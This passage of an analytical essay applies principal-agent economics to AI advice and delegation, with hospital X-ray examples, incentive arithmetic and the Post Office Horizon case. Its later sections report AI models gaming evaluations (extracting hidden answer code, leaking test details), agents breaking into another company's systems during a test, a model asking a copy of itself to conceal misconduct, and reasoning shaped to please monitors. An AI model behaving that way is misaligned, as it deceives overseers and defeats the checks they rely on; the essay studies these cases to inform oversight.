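A small bias therefore destroys a lot of information. At a bias of 0.01, the typical error is almost six times the bias. This also hurts the adviser's results. With a bias of 0.1, its average squared loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the radiologist knew the truth. A developer would gain by binding its tool to honesty, if it could prove that it had done so.

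A biased adviser can be more helpful on questions where its bias does not matter. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer can't trust a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. Similarly, a hospital might doubt the tool's advice that a patient needs a scan but trust its advice on which of two scans to use, if both are equally profitable for the developer.

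A second adviser could also help. If two tools both have accurate information, the hospital can accept their advice when they agree and respond to disagreement in a way that both developers dislike. Neither developer then gains by making its tool exaggerate if the other tool doesn't. But real tools also disagree because they make different unintentional errors, and the hospital would be penalizing developers for those too.

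The radiologist's own knowledge does not necessarily solve the problem. Moreno de Barreda extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a listener who has some information of her own, and finds that the adviser may communicate less as a result. In many cases the lost communication outweighs the value of the listener's information, and both sides are worse off. One reason may be that exaggeration is less risky when the listener gives the adviser's message less weight.

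The model may not describe AI advisers, since it assumes that both sides have worked out the best response to each other. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that uses reinforcement learning to adjust its messages according to the payoffs they bring. If interests agree, the adviser learns to be informative even if its messages begin as noise. If interests conflict, its messages never stop changing but stay highly informative, and payoffs are higher than in any stable outcome of the original model.

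This result is more encouraging, but it assumes a decision-maker who always responds in the best way to the adviser's current behavior. A hospital that reviews its tool once a year would be slow to notice that "urgent" had changed meaning. Many commercial tools also stop learning after release, so the outcome depends on the stage of the cycle at which training stopped.

### Misleading with true statements

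In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser chooses its message after seeing the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies someone who chooses in advance what evidence to produce and must then report it honestly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests and witnesses to use, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

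Out of 100 defendants, the investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and correctly concludes that each of these 60 people has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict.

| What the judge learns | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's chosen evidence | 60% | 70% |
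| The whole truth | 30% | 100% |

The prosecutor doubles the conviction rate compared with full disclosure, without lying. The judge gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone. The duty to report honestly helps the prosecutor, because if he could write whatever he liked after the investigation, he would always write "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and convict nobody.

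The developer of an X-ray tool makes a similar choice when it decides what the tool will flag. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the hospital orders a CT scan whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The tool can identify exactly which patients have cancer, but the developer also sells CT scanners. It could have the tool flag all 30 patients with cancer and 270 healthy ones. Since 10% of the flagged patients would have cancer, the hospital would scan all 300, when 30 scans would have been enough.

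The developer could truthfully advertise that its tool never misses a cancer, and the hospital could confirm this on its own patients. But at 10%, a scan is only just worth its cost to the hospital, so by its own standards the hospital would be no better off than without the tool, scanning nobody. An audit that checked only whether the tool followed its published rule would find nothing wrong. The hospital would do better to ask for the underlying scores and choose its own threshold for scanning. This works only if the scores are as detailed as the tool's own information, and a developer that controls the scores can remove detail from them too.

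The two models imply different remedies. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser whose interests are closer to the listener's gives better information, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer interests can reduce what the sender reveals. A tool that applies a fixed and tested rule to every image resembles their prosecutor. According to *Truthful AI Advisors*, chatbots are usually closer to cheap talk because they answer after seeing the case and cannot commit to a rule that an outsider has verified.

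Developers can also influence a decision by choosing which options the tool lists. If it offers "CT scan now" and "biopsy", a tired radiologist may not think of repeating the X-ray in six weeks. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chose the evidence, but the radiologist may never learn that somebody removed an option. Wording can matter too. "One in ten patients like this has cancer" and "nine in ten patients like this are healthy" state the same fact, but people may react to them differently.

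### When the buyer does not know the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener can discount advice because she knows how biased the adviser is. An organisation that buys a language model often does not know how biased its recommendations are. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that the vendor's training limits which recommendations a model will make, and that the buyer cannot see or renegotiate those limits.

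Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercially attractive one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor the contamination or stop and find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Two of the models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions and values.

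| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured caution | Cases in which pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

In a second test, the two Llama models ranked the competing requests of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability advocates. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. A firm that used the trained model for advice would have adopted the new priorities without choosing them.

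The comparison between the two Llama versions is good evidence that training causes such shifts. The evidence on rigidity is harder to interpret, partly because many buyers would want a model that keeps recommending a halt to contaminated production when profits are at risk. The pressure also came in brief prompts, so the results do not show that a detailed account of the firm's policy would fail to change the advice. All four models were small, and developers have since improved on them. Still, a hospital could use the same method to estimate the bias it needs to correct for, by giving a tool the same case repeatedly and varying one consideration at a time, such as cost or the patient's wishes.

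### Checking instead of trusting

The warehouse example shows how much an independent check of the shelf is worth. An operator who always knew the shelf's condition would let the robot proceed only when the shelf was sound, for an average of 0.7 × 430 = 301 per proposal. Without any information she averages 49, so she should be willing to pay up to 252 for an inspection. If the robot reliably warns her, at a cost of 100 per warning, she averages 271. Inspecting every shelf would then be better than trusting the robot only if each inspection cost less than 30.

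If the robot sometimes fails to warn her, inspection becomes more attractive. Suppose inspection costs 100 per shelf, which leaves her with 201. Relying on the robot's warnings is still better unless it leaves more than about 32% of damaged shelves unreported. She needs to know that failure rate to choose, and she can estimate it by inspecting a random sample of the shelves the robot did not ask about.

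The robot could also send evidence with its request, such as a photograph of the bent bracket. An operator who can recognise a bent bracket would then be able to verify the claim. Sending evidence works less well for a fault in a million lines of code, where the supervisor may need an expert or a second program to interpret it.

Another approach is to train a model to report its own failures. If admitting a mistake lowers the model's reward for the task, training will tend to discourage admissions. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the report only for its accuracy, separately from the work it describes. But the developer can reward accuracy only where it knows the truth, and supervisors most need the reports in cases that nobody can check. The model also can't report mistakes it can't detect.

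Suppose an X-ray tool misreads 100 of 1,000 images. It reports 80 of these errors, and also reports errors on 45 images that it read correctly. A radiologist who reviews the 125 reported images will find 80 errors, and the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that after an update the tool makes just as many errors but reports only 40 of them, with the same number of false alarms. The number of reports falls from 125 to 85, which might look like an improvement, but the error rate among the unreported images rises to 6.6%. To distinguish this from a real improvement, the hospital would have to include some images whose correct readings it already knows.

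A supervisor may also be able to read the model's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a person or another model can check them for signs of trouble. These steps can reveal more than a report because their main use is to help the model reach an answer. In the experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI described earlier, altering this text changed how a model behaved. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. And if the developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model can learn to write its reasoning, like its reports, to please the supervisor.

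Supervisors may also lose some of this access as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. An organisation that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore measure how many known faults its reviewers catch, and do so again before moving to a new model.

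## Conduct no one observes: moral hazard after delegation

Once the hospital has signed the contract, it sees little of what the developer does. The hospital gets the same release notice whether the developer tests each update on every make of scanner or runs a few quick trials. An AI system's work can be just as hard to observe. A report of "no change since the last scan" reads the same whether or not the system opened the earlier scan. The hospital has to judge such work mainly by its results, which depend partly on luck.

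### How large a reward has to be

Suppose thorough testing of an update costs the developer 20 (in thousands of dollars) and raises the chance of a year without a serious fault from 60% to 85%. The hospital can't observe the testing, but it can pay a bonus R for a fault-free year. The developer expects 0.85R − 20 if it tests and 0.60R if it does not, so it tests only if R is at least 20/0.25 = 80. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to p′, the reward for success must satisfy

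R ≥ c / (p′ − p).

The bonus has to be four times the cost of the tests because the developer has a good chance of earning it without them. With a bonus of 80, a developer that tests expects to receive 68 and spends 20, so it gains 48, which economists call an agency rent.

This rent can deter the hospital from paying for worthwhile tests. If a fault-free year is worth 200 to the hospital, testing costs 20 and yields an average benefit of 0.25 × 200 = 50. But the hospital would have to pay an average of 68 in bonuses to get the developer to test, so it offers no bonus and the developer does not test. The bonus is worth paying only if a fault-free year is worth at least 272 to the hospital.

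The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the same tests would cut the annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the bonus for a year without one would have to be at least 2,000, and a developer that never tested would collect it in 98 years out of 100.

The hospital could avoid paying the rent by charging the developer in advance. Yoo and Giannetti's *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* studies a user who cannot see how hard a developer works to make a system behave ethically. The developer pays the user a fixed amount and keeps everything the system earns. A developer that doesn't mind risk then works as hard as it would if the user were watching, because it bears the whole cost of its effort and receives the whole benefit. This arrangement would be hard to use for an X-ray tool, since most of the benefit of an accurate reading goes to patients, and a small developer might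 not survive a bad year. The law can also make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes, if the injured person can prove what happened.

### Rewards for the part that is easy to measure

The developer has several jobs, and the hospital can measure some of them better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a strong reward for the measurable job can then do harm. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. This might make teachers work harder, but critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not measure. They also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to a state test to improve her rating.

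Suppose the developer divides its testing time between a public benchmark, whose score the hospital can see, and trials on the wards' portable machines, which it cannot see. If the developer doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per week of benchmark work reduces to

reward = B₁ − dB₂.

B₁ is the value to the hospital of one more week of work on the benchmark, B₂ is the value of one more week of ward trials, and d is the number of weeks of ward trials that each extra benchmark week displaces. The net value of an extra benchmark week is therefore B₁ − dB₂. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and d is 0.8, this is 10 − 12 = −2, so the hospital should offer no reward for the benchmark score, even though a better score is useful in itself.

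In one model, the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder cares only about the total time he spends, any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his attention into finishing on time. A fixed fee is better, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without extra pay.

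For example, suppose the developer's staff would do ten weeks of tests without a bonus. The value to the hospital is the number of weeks spent on the benchmark multiplied by the number spent on ward trials, so five weeks on each is worth 25. If a bonus for the benchmark score gets the staff to work twelve weeks but spend all twelve on the benchmark, the tests are worth nothing to the hospital.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can use rules where rewards would distort behaviour. The hospital's contract could forbid the developer to install an update until it has run on 200 of the hospital's own images, a condition the hospital can verify. They also find that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The hospital could pay the developer partly by its tool's accuracy and pay a separate firm a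 fixed fee to run the ward trials.

### Hidden choices about the model itself

A developer that runs its tool as an online service also decides how much computation each case gets, and may be able to switch models without telling anyone. Many AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, argue that this pricing encourages a service to use too many tokens on easy problems, or to save money by secretly running a weaker model. They propose paying the service a share of the value of its output.

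In one model of delegation, quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling M. A service that receives a share α delivers a quality of M(1 − τ/α), where τ is the smallest share at which using a given language model covers its costs. Suppose a weak language model has a ceiling of 60 and a τ of 0.04, while a strong one has a ceiling of 90 and a τ of 0.09.

| Share offered | Model the service uses | Quality | What the client keeps |
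|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, if the client could insist on the strong model | Strong | 63 | 44.1 |
| 30%, if the client cannot see the model | Weak | 52 | 36.4 |
| 20%, the best share for the weak model | Weak | 48 | 38.4 |
| About 42%, just enough to make the service switch | Strong | 71 | 41.2 |

The client does best by offering 42%, but being unable to see which model is used still costs it about 3. A client that offers 30% and assumes it is getting the strong model does worse than a client that knowingly pays for the weak model.

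Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curves to six pairs of publicly available models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning programs that played the client and the service settled on terms close to the predicted ones. This supports the calculations, but they assume that the client can always measure quality, and a hospital may wait years to learn whether a reading was right.

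### Training on a score

The X-ray tool's developer trains it by adjusting it towards outputs that score well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the scoring rule with an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. Scoring rules have gaps for similar reasons. Designers fail to foresee some situations, run out of time for others and do not know how to measure some of the things they value. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

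Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward the car for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. They may therefore need to weaken the reward for speed so that it does not outweigh the unreliable reward for cooperation.

The comparison with the builder is limited, because a builder on a fixed fee still does some work, while a system that learned only from rewards would learn nothing if every action received the same reward. A language model is closer to the builder, since it first acquires habits from human writing, and later training on a score may preserve or erode them.

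People also fill the gaps in their contracts. In another of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a worker paid only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase in her way, because she knows that law and custom add a term about not breaking things. A robot trained only on a reward for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that AI systems will also need a way to draw on rules outside their reward.

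*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses an experiment to show how improving a score can remove a safety check. Two AI agents each choose from a list of options with stated values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it has to pay for a check and give up a small reward of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option.

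Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model to raise its overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games always had the highest stated value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant changed the games so that stated value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the option with the lowest value was the unsafe one. Anyone who had monitored only the success rate would have thought that the agents had become safer.

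Malenfant also tested an alternative that rewards a check by how much it improves the result when the hidden danger varies. Five models then kept checking under all three patterns, although the smaller models often failed to use what the checks revealed.

### Is an AI system an agent in the economist's sense?

These examples treat a training score as if it were pay, and several recent papers extend the comparison. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economic theory applies whenever an agent has private information and its goals may differ from those of its principal. The paper cites experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had given them, or deceived people when their goals conflicted.

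*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of trouble: a badly specified objective, missing information, and disagreement among the people the system affects. Fixing one does not fix the others. For example, an X-ray tool could have exactly the objective the hospital wants and still cause harm because nobody can verify its output.

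LaCroix also notes that a human employee arrives with her own interests, whereas an AI system has no inherent values, so a conflict arises only because its designers cannot specify its objective completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point, but add that the origin of the conflict matters less once training has begun. If the training score differs from what people want, the system will act to raise its score at their expense, much as an employee might pursue her own interests.

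Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, are more sceptical. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that research on agency finds only modest losses and is therefore evidence against some predictions of disaster from advanced AI. They reply that the research cannot settle the question. Its models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal, and after a long search Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, while many warnings about AI concern actions nobody has thought of. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the results.

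One reader of Carlier and Davidson's article objected that employers, too, are often unaware of what their employees might do. If that made the standard models useless, economists would have had good reason to replace them. Carlier and Davidson replied that economists they had consulted saw little to learn from models with unaware principals, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions.

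The standard models also assume that agents work for pay, which AI systems do not. Carlier and Davidson consider this the least serious problem, since computing power or another resource could replace a wage. Malenfant's experiment offers some evidence on whether models respond to payoffs at all. In one version, an agent that made a check paid a fee and gave up a reward, but guaranteed its team a success worth 1 in total. With a fee of 0.10 and a lost reward of 0.35, the agent should check, under the incentive condition, only if its share of that success is at least 0.45/(1 − 0), or 45%.

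| Model | Checks when slightly unprofitable | Checks at the break-even point | Checks when slightly profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

These three models behaved much as the theory predicts, but Claude Fable 5 did not. It checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking lowered its payoff, even though it answered questions about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes gave the other agent's safety as the reason. This behavior was a poor predictor of what it did when both agents were free to choose. In that version of the game, its rate of checking dropped from 55.6% when checks cost nothing to 5.6% when they cost 0.15.

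The payoffs in this experiment were also numbers in the instructions. An employer cannot make a worker care about money by telling her to, but a model may respond to payoffs because it was told to maximise its score rather than because the reward motivates it.

Unlike an employee, an AI system also has no outside option, such as another job, so the hospital does not need to offer it enough to stay. The developer can change the system's behaviour directly by retraining it, and no employer can change a worker's behaviour that way.

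The biggest difference between delegating to a person and delegating to an AI system may be why conduct stays hidden. An employer usually has no full record of a worker's day, but a computer can log every step an AI system takes. The difficulty is then finding time to read the log. If an AI agent works overnight and leaves a 500-page log, a supervisor who spends two minutes on each page will need almost 17 hours to read it. How much of the agent's conduct stays hidden therefore depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

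The economic models are therefore much more useful for identifying what a score rewards and which conduct nobody checks than for predicting how large the losses from a very capable AI system could be.

### How a good record ends the checks

Suppose an AI agent prepares a follow-up plan for each patient after comparing the new X-ray with earlier ones. Sometimes it takes a shortcut and uses only the new image. It costs the hospital 20 (now in dollars) to have someone check a case, and an undetected shortcut costs 400 on average. If a check always catches the shortcut, and q is the share of cases with one, checking pays only if

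400q > 20, or q > 5%.

At a rate of 8%, a check saves an average of 32 and is worth its cost. At 2%, it saves only 8, so a hospital that looks only at the current rate will stop checking, even though the rate may have been low because of the checks.

Suppose a human contractor doing the same job saves 10 with each shortcut and loses 40 whenever the hospital catches him. He gains from shortcuts if the hospital checks fewer than 25% of cases. If the hospital checks every case, he takes no shortcuts, and the checks look like a waste of money. If it then stops checking, he takes shortcuts every time. The only stable outcome is for the hospital to check 25% of cases and for him to take shortcuts in 5%.

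In that outcome, a heavier penalty does not reduce the rate of shortcuts, because the hospital responds by checking less. Cheaper checks do reduce the rate, which falls to 1% if a check costs 4 instead of 20.

The hospital can do better by committing in advance to check slightly more than 25% of cases. If the contractor believes it will, he takes no shortcuts. The checks cost about 5 per case, compared with an average loss of 20 per case in the mixed outcome. However, the checks will then find nothing month after month, and a manager who needs to save money may well cancel them.

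An AI system may not respond the same way, because it usually won't know that the checks have stopped. Its rate of shortcuts might stay at 2% until the next update. If the update raises the rate to 15%, the average loss rises from 8 to 60 per case, and a hospital that has stopped checking won't notice. If the hospital instead handles 200 cases a week and still checks 10 at random, at a cost of 1 per case, it has an 80% chance of finding a shortcut in the first week after the update and a 96% chance within two weeks. A single shortcut would not prove that the rate had changed, but it would be a reason to check more cases.

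Checks during training matter more directly, because they affect what the system learns. Suppose honest work scores 0.7 on average, while a shortcut scores 0.9 if reviewers miss it and 0 if they catch it. Training will favour the shortcut if reviewers catch it less than about 22% of the time.

### Scoring a model that cheats

All these calculations require an estimate of how often a system takes shortcuts and what it could have done without them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found it difficult to make such an estimate when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

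METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. The tasks involve software, and METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its draft submissions also included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

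| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest.

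Each method has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure is probably the most relevant to a buyer who needs work done within the rules.

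Breaking the rules of a test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The hospital faces the same difficulty. If its checks catch only half of all shortcuts, a true rate of 8% looks like 4%. The hospital correctly concludes that such a weak check isn't worth its cost of 20. But a check that cost 30 and caught every shortcut would save 32, and the hospital would see no reason in its records to try one.

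METR's work also depended on the company it was assessing. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When one AI agent delegates to another

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A hospital that cannot read long logs might have a second AI system read them, but this works less well if the two systems are prone to the same faults or cooperate. A checker from a different developer might reduce the risk, though the hospital would still need to test it on logs that contain known shortcuts.

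In many systems, one AI agent divides a task and hands the parts to others. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why the supervising agent knows less than the agents below it. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so the supervisor does not see everything the others have read. It also cannot predict a model's behavior from the model's internal numbers. It usually receives an answer without the reasoning that produced it, or with an explanation written afterwards.

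Suppose the hospital's system has one agent find a patient's earlier scans, another compare them with the new one, and a third write the report. The first finds only one of two earlier scans and does not mention that the other is missing. The second correctly reports no change from the scan it received. The third writes "no change from previous scans". The radiologist reads a fluent but false sentence, although two of the three agents did what they were asked with the information they had.

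If different companies run the agents, a given reward also motivates each company less as the chain gets longer. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time with care and 80% without, and care costs 2. A company rewarded for the success of its own step would need a reward of at least 2/0.15, or about 13, to take care. If the hospital can see only whether the final report is right, care at one step affects the reward only when every other step succeeds.

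| Steps in the chain | Reward each company needs if the others are careful | Reward each company needs if the others are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | 99 |

In a chain of ten, the hospital would have to promise each company 21, or 210 in total, for a correct report. Even that would not be enough if each company expected the others to be careless, because its own care would then seldom change the result. The hospital could reduce the cost by checking the steps separately. For example, it could require the first agent to pass on a list of every scan in the patient's record, including those it failed to open, so that the next agent or the radiologist could see what is missing.

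## Who pays for harm when the evidence lies with one side

If the X-ray tool misses a patient's cancer, he can sue, and the risk of having to pay damages gives the developer a reason to test the tool. But the patient has only an X-ray and a late diagnosis, while the developer has the test results that might prove his case. The effect of the law therefore depends on what the patient has to prove.

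A person who sues a tool's developer for negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability requires proof only that the tool caused the harm, and the developer pays no matter how careful the developer was.

### What a court must be able to see

Suppose an untested tool has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. Testing costs $30,000 and halves that chance. The expected annual loss falls from $100,000 to $50,000, so testing is worth its cost.

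Under negligence, a developer that tests spends 30 and pays no damages, provided that courts never blame a careful firm by mistake. One that skips the tests pays only if there is an accident and the victim proves its carelessness. If victims manage this 40% of the time, the developer can expect to pay 0.10 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 40, so testing is cheaper. If they manage it only 25% of the time, it can expect to pay 25 and will not test. In general, it tests only if

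q > c / (pL),

where q is the chance that a victim can prove carelessness, c is the cost of care, p is the chance of an accident without care and L is the loss. Here the threshold is 30%.

Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is 30 + 50 = 80 if it tests and 100 if it does not, so it tests even though no court examines its conduct.

This assumes that the developer can pay. If it has only 500, its expected cost is 30 + 0.05 × 500 = 55 with tests and 0.10 × 500 = 50 without them, so it stops testing. Strict liability gives it a reason to test only if it has more than 600. Strict liability also weakens when victims cannot prove that the tool caused the harm, which is common in medicine because a patient might have died even with an earlier diagnosis.

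| Rule and circumstances | Cost if the developer tests | Cost if it does not | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victims prove carelessness 40% of the time | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Negligence, victims prove carelessness 25% of the time | 30 | 25 | No |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer can pay only 500 | 55 | 50 | No |
| Strict liability, victims prove causation half the time | 55 | 50 | No |

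A negligence rule has an advantage in the last two situations, because care frees the developer from damages instead of halving them. If courts could always recognise carelessness, any developer with more than 300 would test. But courts sometimes blame careful developers too. If victims can prove carelessness 40% of the time, testing stops being worthwhile when courts wrongly blame a careful developer in more than one accident in five.

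Higher damages could make up for a low chance of proof. If that chance is 25%, damages above 1,200 would get the developer to test, but only if it had that much to lose. Legally requiring developers to carry insurance could help when they don't have enough money.

### The Post Office and its computers

In Britain's Post Office Horizon case, the law put the burden of proof on the subpostmasters who ran the branches, although they did not have the evidence. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999. Subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

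Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, he found that Fujitsu employees knew about bugs and defects and that Post Office officials should have known. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that he also concluded that a number of senior people knew the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors.

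The rules of evidence changed just as Horizon arrived. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that this requirement was "somewhat onerous" for prosecutors, as Computer Weekly later revealed. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997. From 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

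Defendants could in principle rebut the presumption, but the evidence they needed was in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* cites Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for many of them, as saying that they had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could do was point to the shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the defendants were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to find the faults.

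The presumption that the computer is right can badly mislead a jury. Suppose that in one year theft causes shortfalls at 50 branches and software faults cause shortfalls at another 50. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, there is a 50% chance that any given shortfall is due to theft. If one person from each branch is tried, a jury that presumes the computer is right will convict all 100, including the 50 who are innocent. Each innocent defendant knows of only one unexplained shortfall, but the company that runs the system can count the complaints from every branch.

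Courts convicted about 1,000 people, and 236 went to prison. Williams said there was a real possibility that the scandal had contributed to 13 suicides. The Post Office's advantage in evidence began to shrink when 555 subpostmasters sued it together, in a case none of them could have financed alone, and their experts could examine Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had been unreliable. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees.

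Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to overturn convictions in bulk. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under it and about £1.44 billion in compensation by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything, so taxpayers bore the cost.

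The police investigation of those who ran the system has moved slowly. By spring 2026, detectives had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028 but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more staff. At the end of November, headlines from the BBC and others, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, reported 15 suspects.

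In the liability model, the chance of proof matters because it makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. For most of the time Horizon was in use, that chance was very low, and the Post Office could even recover the false shortfalls from the subpostmasters, so it had little financial reason to look for faults.

### Restoring the old rule or narrowing the new one

The government called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that software flaws can be very hard for a lone defendant to detect, and that AI makes the presumption more dangerous.

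The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but objected that the old rule would now cover text messages, emails, medical records and vehicle records, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Baroness Kidron replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, that is also a reason to examine it. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* also records Levitt's interest in a narrower rule for convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

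Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment and asked the government to propose its own. By May, the bill had become the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

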